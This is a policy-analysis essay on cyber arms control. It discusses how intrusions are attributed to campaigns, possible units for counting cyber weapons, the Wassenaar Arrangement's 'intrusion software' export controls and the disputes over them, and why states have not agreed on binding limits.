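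To decide whether two intrusions belong to the same campaign, analysts compare the attackers' infrastructure, tools, targets and timing. Baiardi and Sammartino cite the widely used diamond model, which describes any intrusion by its adversary, infrastructure, capability and victim. If two break-ins a week apart used the same control server and the same unusual malware against two ministries, an analyst would probably assign them to the same campaign, though each kind of evidence can be misleading.

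Control infrastructure can pass from one group to another. In a campaign identified in September 2022, intruders registered expired internet domains that the old Andromeda malware had used for its control servers, then sent their own malware to selected Andromeda victims in Ukraine. An analyst who relied on the domains alone would wrongly connect this espionage to the earlier Andromeda infections. The same analyst could easily mistake Operation Ghost for several operations, because APT29 used separate control infrastructure for each victim. Some attackers control their malware through legitimate services such as Telegram or GitHub, which thousands of unrelated people use.

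Tools are poor evidence when anybody can get them. The attackers in the 2019 Frankenstein campaign relied mainly on open-source tools pieced together from unrelated projects. A campaign's targets can also change. The intruders behind Operation Dust Storm moved from government and defence targets to Japanese companies, but ATT&CK still lists their work as one campaign.

The SolarWinds operation has several possible starting dates, which makes time a less objective criterion than it might seem. The company found signs that the intruders had been in its systems since at least January 2019, while ATT&CK's record runs from August 2019 to January 2021. The intruders made a trial change to Orion in October 2019, and customers received the first altered versions in March 2020. CyOTE lists the length of the compromise as nine months. ATT&CK counts this operation and the five-day ransomware intrusion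 as one campaign each.

Analysts have to judge whether similar attacks belong to one operation, and different organisations reach different judgements. In 2020 researchers described three espionage operations, Dream Job, North Star and Interception, in which attackers used fake job offers as bait, and noticed similarities in the bait and some of the code. By 2022 researchers were using Operation Dream Job as an umbrella term for the other two. The same activity can therefore count as one operation or several, depending on whose reports a treaty body reads. Researchers found that Operation Spalax, a campaign against Colombian organisations, shared some infrastructure with earlier campaigns, but they kept it separate because they thought there were enough differences.

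Sophos' *Counter Threat Unit researchers publish threat group definitions* attributes such differences partly to what each organisation can see, since they have different markets, sources and data. It treats it as normal that their views "sometimes fundamentally disagree". MITRE ATT&CK notes that researchers also draw the boundaries of groups differently, with some reporting all of North Korea's state-sponsored activity under the name Lazarus Group and others dividing it among several groups. Such disputes would matter less under a treaty, because every North Korean group would count toward North Korea's total, but disputes over where one campaign stops and another starts would still change that total.

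Analysts also revise their conclusions. In December 2020, FireEye tracked the SolarWinds intruders under a new label, UNC2452, in its report *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims*. The company merged that label with APT29 only in April 2022, about a year after the American and British governments had blamed Russia.

### A cap on conduct

All this evidence comes from intrusions that have already started. Before an operation begins, there are no victims to compare, and there may be no servers or malware. An operation can also stay hidden long after it begins. According to GAO's *SolarWinds cyberattack demands significant federal and private sector response*, FireEye detected an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020. By then the intruders had been inside SolarWinds for nearly two years.

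A cap on operations would therefore limit how many operations a state carries out, but not the size of its arsenal. A state could comply by leaving a huge arsenal unused, and its rivals would learn of a breach only after someone had been attacked.

The case for this choice is still strong, because operations do the harm and attackers can carry them out with very different tools. Sandworm attacked Ukraine's electricity supply in 2015, 2016 and 2022, and ATT&CK has a separate campaign for each attack. The group used BlackEnergy and a disk-wiping program in 2015 and malware called Industroyer in 2016. Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023) found that in 2022 it probably tripped the circuit breakers by using functions already present in the victim's control system. The power cut coincided with mass missile strikes across Ukraine. Sandworm later released a new variant of a data-wiping program in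 the victim's office network. A cap on destructive payloads would have covered that program, but not the use of the control system's own functions to cut the power.

A limit on operations would also still be useful if AI made every exploit and implant cheap, because it doesn't depend on tools being scarce. No state would have to open its arsenal to inspectors, since much of the evidence is on the victims' networks, and victims have good reason to look for it. Governments already focus largely on operations when they respond to cyber conflict. When the United States announced sanctions in April 2021, an official called "activities like SolarWinds" reckless and unacceptable. The official was objecting to what Russia had done with SUNBURST, not to its having such a program.

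But this supports regulating operations much more than it supports counting them. Suppose each state were allowed ten disruptive operations a year. An attacker could call a year of blackouts in one country a single campaign, and ATT&CK's definition would give it some support, since the attacks had common targets and objectives. The victim would count each blackout as a separate operation. Somebody would also have to decide which state was responsible for each operation. *Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace* (Reinhold, 2023) proposes a technical way for a state to make it plausible that it took no part in an attack, which might clear a wrongly suspected state without identifying the one responsible.

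A treaty that permitted a fixed number of attacks on power stations would also be strange. If such attacks were banned, each of Sandworm's three would be a violation, and nobody would need to decide whether they were one operation or three. States have negotiated such rules of conduct at the United Nations. The best reason to limit operations is therefore also a reason to abandon a numerical cap.

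### The five candidates compared

The ratings below are judgements about typical cases. Malware is counted by payload, the unit that worked best for Stuxnet, and implants are counted by installation.

| Candidate | Boundary | Persistence | Distinguishable | Identification before use | Comparability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Exploits | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
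| Implants | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Frameworks | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Operations | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |

Malware rates a little lower for identification than Stuxnet's payloads did, because few payloads are as distinctive. Implants get a "partly" because they can sit in place for months before anyone triggers a payload, which gives defenders some chance to find them. The rating for frameworks covers both PIPEDREAM, which specialists recognised before any known destructive use, and Cobalt Strike, which may be on a computer only because the owner hired someone to test its security.

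## Export controls: listing cyber tools without counting them

States have agreed on some shared rules for selling cyber tools, which officials can apply without counting anything. The main ones come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that draws up common lists of weapons and dual-use goods whose export each member should control. In the mid-1990s it replaced a Cold War body that had kept Western technology from the Soviet bloc. Its members include the United States, Russia and Ukraine, but China and Israel were still outside in 2019. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) emphasises how much the arrangement leaves to national discretion. Members agree on the lists, but each decides how to apply them, and none can veto another's sale.

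In 2013 the members added an entry on "intrusion software". Anderson's *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce* (2015), written with five advocacy groups, traces the entry to French and British proposals. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, archives from the fallen governments showed that Western companies had sold them surveillance technology. The main worry was therefore spyware for police and intelligence agencies, with sabotage second.

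### The definition, clause by clause

Software must meet two conditions to qualify. First, it must be "specially designed or modified" to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus products and firewalls, or to defeat protective countermeasures. These countermeasures include sandboxes and address space layout randomisation, which shuffles a program's parts in memory so that an attacker cannot predict where they are.

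The software must also do at least one of two things:

- extract data from a device, or modify data on it;
- change the "standard execution path" of a program so that it runs instructions from outside.

Most implants do the first, including the hidden program at the waterworks, which avoids detection and can copy files or change settings. A typical exploit, such as the one at the waterworks, does the second. That exploit would qualify if its makers had also designed it to get past a countermeasure.

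The definition does not depend on whether a tool destroys anything. It covers spying tools, which Herr and Rosenzweig refuse to call weapons, and it may miss some sabotage. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password and runs an undisguised disk-wiping program might not be covered, because the program does not need to hide or defeat any defenses.

The definition excludes debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, copy-protection software, programs that owners install to track or recover their devices, and hypervisors, which run several virtual computers on one machine.

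### Why the malware itself needs no licence

The control list includes equipment and software for generating, commanding or delivering intrusion software, and technology (such as designs and technical assistance) for developing it. The members defined intrusion software but did not put it on the list itself.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's drafters controlled the tools around intrusion software rather than the malware itself. A British official gave two reasons in the Arrangement's briefing slides, *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017). Each instance of intrusion software is different, and any infected device would be a potential export violation, so somebody who flew abroad with an infected laptop might have exported malware without knowing it. These are close to the problems with counting files and installed copies, and controlling the tools avoided both. Privacy International's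 *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* reports another reason, given by officials and technical experts involved in the drafting: direct controls would have discouraged researchers from sending malware samples to antivirus companies.

In *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, Anderson applied the entry to the catalogues of two spyware companies, FinFisher and Hacking Team.

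| Product | What it does | Do the controls cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| FinSpy and RCS | Spy on the infected device | No |
| FinSpy Agent and RCS Console | Let the operator configure the spyware and view the results | Yes |
| FinSpy Master and RCS Server | Collect data from infected devices | Yes |
| FinFly ISP | Inserts spyware into files as people download them | Yes |
| FinUSB | Infects a computer through its USB port | Yes |
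| Metasploit | Tests defences by breaking in | No, because it is freely available |

FinFisher sold its spyware by the target, charging at least €1,170 per device. The trade therefore had a unit for counting spyware, though the drafters of the export controls did not need it. A treaty could hardly adopt this unit, because a state that writes its own spyware doesn't buy licences. The controlled products also differ greatly in scope. In Turkmenistan, FinFly ISP gave the authorities access to all international internet traffic, while FinUSB infects a computer that someone can physically reach. An export official can assess each product on its merits, but a treaty that capped their number would have to specify how much each one counts relative to the others.

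### What security researchers objected to

Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) argued that the Wassenaar Arrangement's definition of "intrusion software" describes ordinary engineering, and that the controls put research and defence at risk. Microsoft's Detours library changes the execution paths of programs so that engineers can patch, monitor and debug them. BlackICE, an early personal firewall, installed itself by changing the execution path of Windows. Exempting malware samples from the controls did not help much, they argued, because researchers now need to exchange the tools that find flaws and generate exploits, which the entry does control. They proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, roughly software that sends out other people's data without informed permission.

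Their two examples, Detours and BlackICE, are weaker than they look. Both meet the second condition, but the definition also requires that the makers designed the software to evade monitoring or defeat a countermeasure. Anderson lists BlackICE as falling outside the definition. The point about research tools is harder to answer, because an exploit generator that ignored modern countermeasures would be of little use.

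Bratus (2015) made a deeper objection in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*. The drafters wanted to describe what software does without asking what anyone intends, but nothing in a program's code marks one execution path as "standard". The standard path is whatever the programmers meant to happen, and they may disagree or have forgotten. The definition therefore depends on what the people who wrote the target intended, whereas the dispute over the Tallinn Manual and its rivals concerned the attacker's intentions. Some features sit almost unused for twenty years before an attacker finds a use for them, and only then do the developers call them flaws. A security patch also fits the definition, because it changes a program's path to include instructions from outside.

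Ruohonen and Kimppa find the wording both too broad and too narrow. The clause on extracting data might cover forensic tools, and the one on modifying data could conflict with a separate exemption for software updates. The text lists antivirus products as monitoring tools, but they also extract data from computers. Like Detours, many of these examples would still have to meet the first condition to be controlled. Ruohonen and Kimppa find the wording too narrow because many exploits do not need outside instructions. Other exploits are hard to classify, such as when an attacker types a database command into a website's search box. The site is supposed to accept text from outside and act on it, so it is hard to say which text counts as an instruction.

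Readers disagreed about whether the entry covers exploits. Negotiators told Just Security, a law and policy site, that they had not meant to control exploits, and Anderson thought the text did not cover the exploit market. But Herr and Rosenzweig took the clause on execution paths to describe exploits, and the US Commerce Department's first draft rule treated proprietary research on vulnerabilities as controlled technology.

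### The American retreat and the present rule

The department published that draft in May 2015. According to its notice in the Federal Register (2021), it received almost 300 comments, most of which raised three problems: the entries covered more than the drafters intended, they burdened legitimate business with licences, and the control on technology could cripple research. Anderson and the advocacy groups, who supported controls on surveillance exports, complained that the draft omitted an exemption for mass-market software that Wassenaar's text allowed.

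The United States went back to the other members instead of amending the draft, and in December 2017 it obtained three changes. The phrase "command and control" replaced wording about operating intrusion software or communicating with it. One new note exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents, and another exempted products that only provide basic software updates. Ruohonen and Kimppa report that the United States had wanted to remove the concept of intrusion software. They doubt that the new exemptions settle much, since an exploit may still be controlled or exempt depending on the circumstances.

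The European Union had put the 2013 entry into effect about a year after its adoption, as iTnews' *Infosec pros hit back over new UK software export controls* records. The American rule took effect only on 7 March 2022, and a final version followed on 26 May, according to Soliman, De and Nadadur (2022). Its central feature is an exception that lets companies export the listed tools to most destinations without a licence. The text in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, current to 6 August 2026, has not changed since that final version. The exception does not apply if:

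- the destination is on a short list of countries;
- the customer is a government body in one of a longer list of countries;
- the customer is a private body in certain of those countries, unless it is, for example, a bank, an insurer, a hospital or an American subsidiary;
- the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the tool on a system without its owner's authorisation.

A company can therefore send a program to a bank without a licence but need one to send the same program to a ministry in the same country, and the number of copies does not affect whether it needs a licence.

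Governments are still working mainly on the trade in cyber tools. The Pall Mall Process is an international effort to deal with commercial hacking tools. In *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls*, Brockmann (2026) advises supporters of the process's code of practice on licensing these tools. In November 2026 the United States joined Britain and France in backing voluntary guidelines for the industry, although human rights groups thought the guidelines fell short, as Starks (2026) reports in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*.

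### A separate rule for each part

Herr and Rosenzweig would divide the controls differently, based on their three parts of malware. Under American law, the Commerce Department licenses exports of dual-use goods, and the State Department licenses exports of military articles, which appear on a munitions list.

| Part | Proposed treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation method | Outside export control | It is infrastructure, such as a network of hijacked computers, and other laws already forbid building one |
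| Exploit | Dual-use list | Testers and attackers use the same ones |
| Destructive payload | Munitions list | Testers have no need to damage a client's system |
| Other payloads, including spyware | Neither list | They destroy nothing |
| All three parts, with a destructive payload | Munitions list | Together they make a weapon |

This draws finer distinctions than a single category of "cyber weapon". It also reverses much of the Wassenaar approach, which controls the spyware operator's console but not payloads, however destructive. The US Commerce Department took the opposite position on spyware, justifying its 2021 rule partly by the risk of surveillance and espionage.

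Herr and Rosenzweig regard their model's good fit with existing law as evidence for the model. That seems generous, because they also call the standards for inclusion on the two lists "remarkably imprecise and indefinite", and many other schemes might fit such standards equally well. They leave open how to word a rule on exploits, the question that caused most of the trouble in 2015.

A licensing system has little need for a count. Suppose a company sells a foreign police force a console, a delivery device and ten add-on modules. The authorities could treat the package as one item or twelve, which might change the paperwork but not the decision about whether the police force should have it. Overlapping categories are not a serious problem either. Under the 2021 rule, a cyber tool that also meets the definitions for encryption products and for secret listening devices falls under the strictest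 of the three controls. A treaty with a ceiling of fifty weapons would have to specify whether the package counted as one or twelve, and whether a tool in three categories counted three times.

### Why a licence can be vague and a cap cannot

A licensing decision concerns one transfer, with a known seller, buyer and date. The official has to recognise the item only at that moment, and does not need to find it again after the sale or compare it with another country's. The seller also has a reason to help. Privacy International notes that British exporters can ask the authorities whether a product needs a licence, and that the answer depends partly on what its makers originally designed it for. Of the five tests for a unit of count, the one that mainly matters for licensing is whether the item can be recognised before use. Even its likeness to harmless tools matters less when the official can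 look at who is buying.

Vague wording still causes problems, as the researchers' protests show, but governments could reduce them by exempting trusted customers and harmless purposes. A cap can't use similar exemptions, because the holders of the weapons are the states it is meant to restrain. Mistakes also matter more under a cap. An exporter who applies for an unnecessary licence loses time and money, whereas a state that counts a framework as one weapon when its rival counts five may be accused of a violation.

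Licensing also does not limit the largest arsenals. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) gives the purpose of responsible transfers as "preventing destabilising accumulations". Yet a state that writes its own tools and does not export them could accumulate as many as it liked while following every rule.

### Could the list become a treaty definition?

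There is a reasonable case for starting with the export list. Herr and Rosenzweig, who wanted a definition that could be applied to a tool before its use, see Wassenaar as a possible vehicle for international coordination. The intrusion software entry can be applied in that way, and rival states have both agreed to it and revised it. The same lists also contain thresholds as precise as the 16.5-tonne threshold for battle tanks. The Wassenaar Arrangement slides give the example of drones, which are controlled if they can fly for more than an hour, or for at least half an hour if they can also cope with 25-knot winds.

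The entry on intrusion software has no such number. Anderson points out that it describes behaviour, while neighbouring entries often rely on measured performance. A treaty could work without a number if the parties interpreted the wording the same way, but in the 2015 draft one member read it far more broadly than the negotiators said they had intended. A licensing system can tolerate such differences because it leaves decisions to national discretion. Under a shared ceiling, they would repeat the problem with the Moscow Treaty, in which each side counted by its own method.

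Software in the public domain needs no export licence, which makes sense for trade because controlling something anyone can download achieves little. Under a treaty with the same exemption, a state could remove a tool from the count by publishing it and then keep using it. The controls also leave out the malware itself, so a cap on listed items would count consoles and delivery systems, even though one console can direct any number of implants. If negotiators included the malware, they would again face the official's objection that every instance is different.

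The entry could therefore help negotiators with part of the qualification question, because it provides tested wording and a record of the ordinary tools it covers by accident, but it provides no counting rule. It would be more useful in an agreement not to supply such tools to certain governments or armed groups, since that agreement would also govern transfers.

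## Why states have not agreed on a unit

A limit on cyber weapons themselves would require counting them, which Wassenaar's export controls do not. Governments have discussed such weapons for about thirty years without agreeing on a unit. Some scholars blame the technology. Others think that governments with skilled hackers do not want a limit. If so, those governments have had little reason to decide what counts as one weapon.

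### What governments have proposed

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) cites a newspaper report that American and Russian military delegations met in 1996 to discuss banning cyber weapons. Russia then took the matter to the United Nations, where it has introduced resolutions since 1998. According to the same report, Russia repeatedly called for disarmament treaties and the United States consistently opposed them.

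The two sides also disagreed about what the weapons were. In 2009 the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group whose members include Russia and China, concluded an information security agreement that treats the technologies and methods of "information war" as information weapons. Its definition of information war includes "brainwashing to destabilize society and state". *Arms Control 2.0* (Mulbry 2021) reports that commentators saw this as an attempt to justify censorship. In 2008, at a UN disarmament conference, the Russian defence official Sergei Korotkov had said that a government commits aggression when it promotes ideas online to subvert another government.

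Both sides would presumably accept that a payload designed to stop a city's water pumps is a weapon. Under the Shanghai definition, a foreign campaign to persuade residents that their water is poisoned could also be one. A limit on weapons would then need a rule for counting articles, accounts or rumours, and Western governments that accepted it would be agreeing to limit speech.

States have found it easier to agree on conduct than on a unit. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts recommended that states not attack certain civilian infrastructure in peacetime, not interfere with computer emergency response teams, and help a state that asks for assistance during an attack. The G20 later endorsed the rule on infrastructure, according to an article in China-US Focus. In 2021 all UN members accepted a set of norms by consensus, but the norms are not binding and include no means of verification.

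The latest UN working group on cyber security adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025, after four years of work. According to Meyer (2026) in *Global Cyber Security*, a major result was the UN's first permanent mechanism for discussing the subject. The General Assembly endorsed the report in resolution 80/16, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

The new body, the Global Mechanism, started slowly. Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* reports that Iran and Russia asked for changes to the agenda in March 2026, and that the meeting ended without agreement on the agenda or on who would help to lead the talks. The first full session took place from 20 to 24 July. NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), published by a Russian association that favours a binding treaty, reports that Russia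 pressed for legally binding agreements, a better directory of government contacts for emergencies, and cyber exercises run by the UN. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls the process permanent, "single-track" and based on consensus. One opponent could therefore block a binding limit. The mechanism's thematic groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026.

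The other agreements that Vaynman and Volpe list do not limit arsenals either. The Budapest Convention of 2001 standardises national criminal law on cybercrime. The Shanghai states declared their opposition to information wars in 2009 but did not promise to give up any weapons. In 2015 Russia and China agreed to cooperate on information security, and the United States and China made a narrow agreement on industrial espionage.

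Neither Vaynman and Volpe nor Mulbry mentions an official proposal that named a countable unit, though their surveys are short and may have missed one. The proposals they describe are for bans, rules of conduct and controls on transfers, none of which needs a unit. As far as the public record shows, governments have not argued over rival rules for counting cyber weapons the way Washington and Moscow did over bombers.

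### A theory based on the technology

Vaynman and Volpe think the technology itself does much to prevent agreement. In their theory, inspectors must see enough to catch a state that cheats, but no government will let them see so much that they learn how to defeat its other forces. Two properties of a technology determine how serious this dilemma is.

*Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions differ in appearance, development or deployment, and on how long it takes to convert one into the other. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft, because nuclear technology has few uses and is usually kept separate from everything else. But inspectors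 searching for a forbidden computer program would need access to computers that hold many other secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe applied the theory to 24 technologies. They split some of these into periods, which gave 29 episodes.

| Can observers tell military from civilian uses? | How widespread is the technology? | Expected prospects for arms control | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Few uses | Best | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970 |
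| No | Few uses | Modest, with intrusive inspections | 6 | Nuclear technology |
| Yes | Many uses | Modest, with limited inspections or none | 16 | Warships |
| No | Many uses | Worst | 5 | Cyber weapons |

The table simplifies a few mixed cases. Chemical weapons, for example, have a narrow military role, but the civilian chemical industry is enormous.

Vaynman and Volpe rate cyber weapons low on distinguishability and high on integration throughout the period from 1969 to 2020, and describe the outcome as "consideration but no agreement". Distinguishability is low partly because attackers and defenders use the same tools, such as Nmap, a free program that scans networks for weaknesses. Integration is high because many organisations use such tools. Companies spent between $1 billion and $2 billion in 2021 on simulated attacks to test their defences, and governments use similar software for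 spying and sabotage.

The authors rated 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support for the theory, one as moderate support, five as neutral and none as evidence against it.

### The Space Shuttle dispute

The study's most detailed case of failure is a series of talks on anti-satellite weapons. In the 1960s satellites had few uses, and American intelligence officers were confident they could tell scientific satellites from weapons. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 therefore restricted weapons in orbit without providing for verification. By the 1970s telling them apart had become much harder, because a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it.

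In 1978 President Carter's administration set out to negotiate a verifiable ban on anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators frequently asked to put the Space Shuttle, which had not yet flown, on the list of banned systems. They feared it could attack their satellites or even drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow. The Americans regarded it as a civilian craft and refused, but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check that it would never serve as a weapon. The Americans had similar suspicions about Soviet spacecraft, and in 1982 the CIA concluded that the Soviet space station Mir would provide cover for military research.

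Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, in 1981–82 and again in 1987–89. In a 1984 report to Congress, the Reagan administration said that a comprehensive ban was "impossible to verify" because some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. It also said that inspections could reveal too much about American uses of space.

Vaynman and Volpe point out that the same two governments signed a ballistic missile treaty in June 1979, while the first round of satellite talks was making little progress. The two governments also agreed to missile inspections in 1987 and 1991. Bad relations therefore cannot fully explain why the satellite talks failed, although both governments may have wanted the missile treaties more.

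The Shuttle dispute was about whether the Shuttle qualified as a weapon, and the proposed ban did not require a number. The case shows that talks can fail over dual use even when the objects are large, few and easy to count, but it helps much less to explain why nobody has defined one cyber weapon.

### What the coding can show

Vaynman and Volpe strengthened their study by examining every technology that met their criteria instead of picking convenient examples. They also left out components and support technologies, such as semiconductors and electricity. Most of these would have fallen into the worst category for arms control, and no agreements limit them, so including them would have made the theory look better supported than it is.

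Some of their evidence comes from officials who had no theory to defend. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military. When the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles in 1964, the Americans wanted to inspect both space and missile sites, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By 1971 American analysts could easily tell space rockets from missiles, because the rockets had grown larger and the missiles had moved into underground silos. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides reached agreements. This is good evidence that a technical change can make a limit possible.

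The ratings are weaker evidence than these documents. The same people rated both the technologies and the outcomes, and they almost certainly knew how most of the negotiations had ended. A published codebook limits the room for bias but does not remove it. The theory also makes loose predictions for its middle categories. It predicts "modest" prospects for technologies that are hard to distinguish but have few uses, so both the failure of the early missile talks and the success of nuclear inspections count as strong support.

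Vaynman and Volpe also seem to treat cases without agreements unevenly. They rate hypersonic vehicles and early firearms as neutral because other factors made arms control unattractive, but they rate motor vehicles as strong support. It seems that a lack of interest in arms control could explain that case too.

The cyber case has two further problems. First, the authors quote no negotiator who gave up on an agreement because of the technology's properties, though for satellites they quote memoranda in which officials worry about verification. They show only that cyber weapons have the expected properties and that no agreement followed. Second, the report of American opposition to the Russian resolutions gives no reason for it.

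Vaynman and Volpe also treat all families of malware and network attacks as one technology, so Nmap and the valve payload in Stuxnet get the same rating, although the payload is much easier to tell from legitimate software. Rating payloads, exploits and frameworks separately might show that some are easier to limit than others.

### Obstacles besides counting

Borghard and Lonergan (2018), in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, treat counting as an obstacle. They ask how a state could count weapons that cannot be destroyed and that their owner could keep regenerating. They add that many cyber weapons work only against particular systems, so even a correct total would be a poor measure of a state's strength. The skill of a state's hackers might be easier to assess, but it is not a quantity, and governments would struggle to limit it because so many skilled people work outside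 government.

They list three other obstacles. Techniques change so quickly that an agreement could be out of date "before the ink has even had time to dry". Verification would require a government to open all its networks to inspectors, because people can write malicious software almost anywhere. The inspectors would then learn about weaknesses they could exploit. Finally, a state that discovered a violation would have to identify the culprit, convince the other parties and find a proportionate response, perhaps long after the event.

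During the Cold War, states could avoid some inspections by photographing each other from satellites. Borghard and Lonergan explain that this approach works less well for cyber weapons, because a spy who wants to see a rival's arsenal has to break into its networks. The rival cannot tell whether the intruder is checking compliance or preparing an attack, so trying to verify a treaty could start the kind of crisis the treaty was meant to prevent.

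If Borghard and Lonergan are right, states with a perfect unit would know what to count but would still have no safe way to count it. Their argument concerns what states are able to do and does not imply that states have no interest in restraint. They recommend confidence-building measures, which can improve communication between rivals without limiting their weapons.

### Do governments want a limit?

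Burgers and Robinson (2018), in *Keep Dreaming*, accept that states have a "genuine interest" in the idea of cyber arms control, but see no reason for any country to restrict its own industry first. A country that did so would lose sales in a market they put at tens of billions of dollars, pay for enforcement and drive skilled people abroad. It would also become less secure, because research on attack tools helps defenders too.

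A joint agreement could in principle solve this problem, because every country would make the same sacrifices. But each country would gain the most by cheating while the others complied, and Burgers and Robinson think cheating would be easy because investigators often cannot trace a cyber weapon to its maker. They note that Russia and China have raised the idea of a treaty while conducting offensive operations. Russia's proposals are therefore weak evidence that it wants to restrain itself.

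American opposition fits this view, since a state that is ahead has more to lose from a limit. Vaynman and Volpe mention a similar argument about nuclear weapons. Many scholars think rivals negotiate limits only when they are roughly equal, and China seems unwilling to negotiate before it catches up with the United States. But the United States might also have opposed a cyber treaty because it expected Russia to cheat or feared that Russia would use the treaty to censor speech.

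For *Challenges for Cyber Arms Control* (2023), Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter reviewed the literature and asked experts what the main challenges were and whether measures from the Chemical Weapons Convention could work for cyber weapons. The answers support both explanations. One expert said that these are not physical systems "that can be counted or weighed". Another said that cyber weapons are so useful for war, intelligence and corporate espionage that governments "are not going to give up the advantage".

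The study shows which obstacles experts have in mind, but it cannot show which of them stopped an agreement. Its interview guide also lists dual use, the difficulty of definition, technological change and verification as known problems before the questions about challenges. If the interviewers read this introduction aloud, that may be partly why the experts mentioned the same problems.

The study's practical advice is the title of ESMT Berlin's press release, *Sanction the use of cyberweapons, not the weapons themselves* (2024). One expert described this as "behavioral regulation, not technology regulation", and another suggested that the countries with such weapons should agree on which targets are acceptable. Regulating use would remove the need for a unit, but attackers would still have to be identified, and one expert thought that verification would require a globally recognised way of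 doing so.

### The case for a treaty

Some writers think a treaty is feasible. A *New York Times* editorial called for limits on the "cyberarms race", modelled on the Cold War nuclear treaties. Paul Rosenzweig, who with Herr proposed the three-part model of malware, replied that negotiators must know what a cyber weapon is before they can regulate it. Lawfare's *On Cyber Arms Control (Apropos of the New York Times Editorial)* agrees and adds that this is not the only basic problem. Some experts who spoke to Euronews (2024) even doubted that cyber weapons exist as a category, because the word "weapon" suggests physical force.

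Mulbry thinks states can agree on a definition, and proposes a treaty that would pair a general definition with a list of specific types of software, such as self-spreading worms. The treaty would bring in exporters outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, such as China and Israel, and would cover transfers of cyber weapons to governments and private buyers. Governments would normally refuse to export tools designed to harm people or critical infrastructure, as members of an existing missile technology arrangement do for the most dangerous missiles. They would also share records of transfers, which could help investigators trace an attack.

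The hardest part of agreeing on a unit is defining a cyber weapon. Mulbry suggests that Western governments may have become more willing to treat some disinformation software as a weapon since Russia interfered in their elections, but defers the question of how to protect free speech, the issue on which the Shanghai and Western definitions differ most.

There are also practical reasons to doubt that a treaty could control transfers of software. Burgers and Robinson recall that when the United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, opponents published one program's source code in a book and printed code on T-shirts. For conventional weapons, the Arms Trade Treaty already requires exporters to assess the risk of serious human rights violations. According to the Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control*, it had 113 parties by early 2024, but Russia and India had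 not joined, and the United States had signed it but announced in 2019 that it would not become a party. A similar treaty on software could easily miss the most important exporters.

Even if Mulbry is right that states can define cyber weapons, the proposal doesn't show that states can count them, because a treaty on transfers doesn't require a count.

Other advocates draw on the history of nuclear verification, which once looked hopeless too. American aircraft with radiation sensors detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. The National Interest's *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* argues that better sensors led to treaties only when people also found new ways to structure the agreements. The argument has some merit, because negotiators often chose units they could observe, such as launchers and bombers, which satellites can photograph. But an exploit stored on a disk, unlike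 a nuclear explosion, leaves no traces that a distant aircraft can detect. A new design for a cyber treaty would still have to be based on something observable.

A Wilson Center paper makes a more modest case for negotiating some limits on cyberattacks with Russia. Part of its argument is that government and industry already struggle to recruit enough people to defend their networks. It also points out that earlier arms treaties served their purpose for years, even though several are no longer in force.

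Several proposals give up on limiting arsenals. Schulze's *The State of Cyber Arms Control* (2020) reviews plans modelled on traditional treaties and considers an international version of the "vulnerabilities equities process", by which a government decides whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for its own use. The Stimson Center recommends narrower agreements on particular threats instead of one general treaty. In the European Leadership Network's *Cyber arms control* (2020), Futter argues that the prospects depend on what negotiators are trying to control, and that people tend to think too narrowly about what an arms control agreement looks like. These proposals may well be more realistic than limits on arsenals, but they do not settle what counts as one weapon.

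### Cause or symptom

The lack of a unit is probably not the main reason states have failed to agree on limits for cyber weapons, because they have not found it much easier to agree on binding measures that do not need one. Russia has sought binding agreements for decades, but the United States opposed the idea, even though a ban would not have required anyone to count weapons. States have accepted norms that need no unit, but these are voluntary, so they are weak evidence of how much restraint governments would accept.

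The bomber rule and the Moscow Treaty also suggest that states can work around a bad unit or a missing definition when they want an agreement. If the United States and Russia had wanted a cap on cyber weapons as much, the record would probably include at least a few crude proposals, such as a limit on destructive payloads or on the staff of military hacking units.

This suggests that the missing unit is more a result of the deadlock than a cause of it. The talks stalled over whether to have a binding treaty and what it should cover, before anyone needed a counting rule. But the evidence is not conclusive, because the public record would look much the same if diplomats had seen that every possible unit would fail and so never proposed one. The failed missile freeze of 1964 also shows that two governments can be interested enough to negotiate and still be stopped by a technical problem.

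The technology might also explain both facts. Software is hard to count because it is easy to copy, split and disguise. Any limit on it would be hard to verify because it runs on computers that governments will not open to rivals. If so, inventing a unit would solve the counting problem but not the more serious problem of verification.

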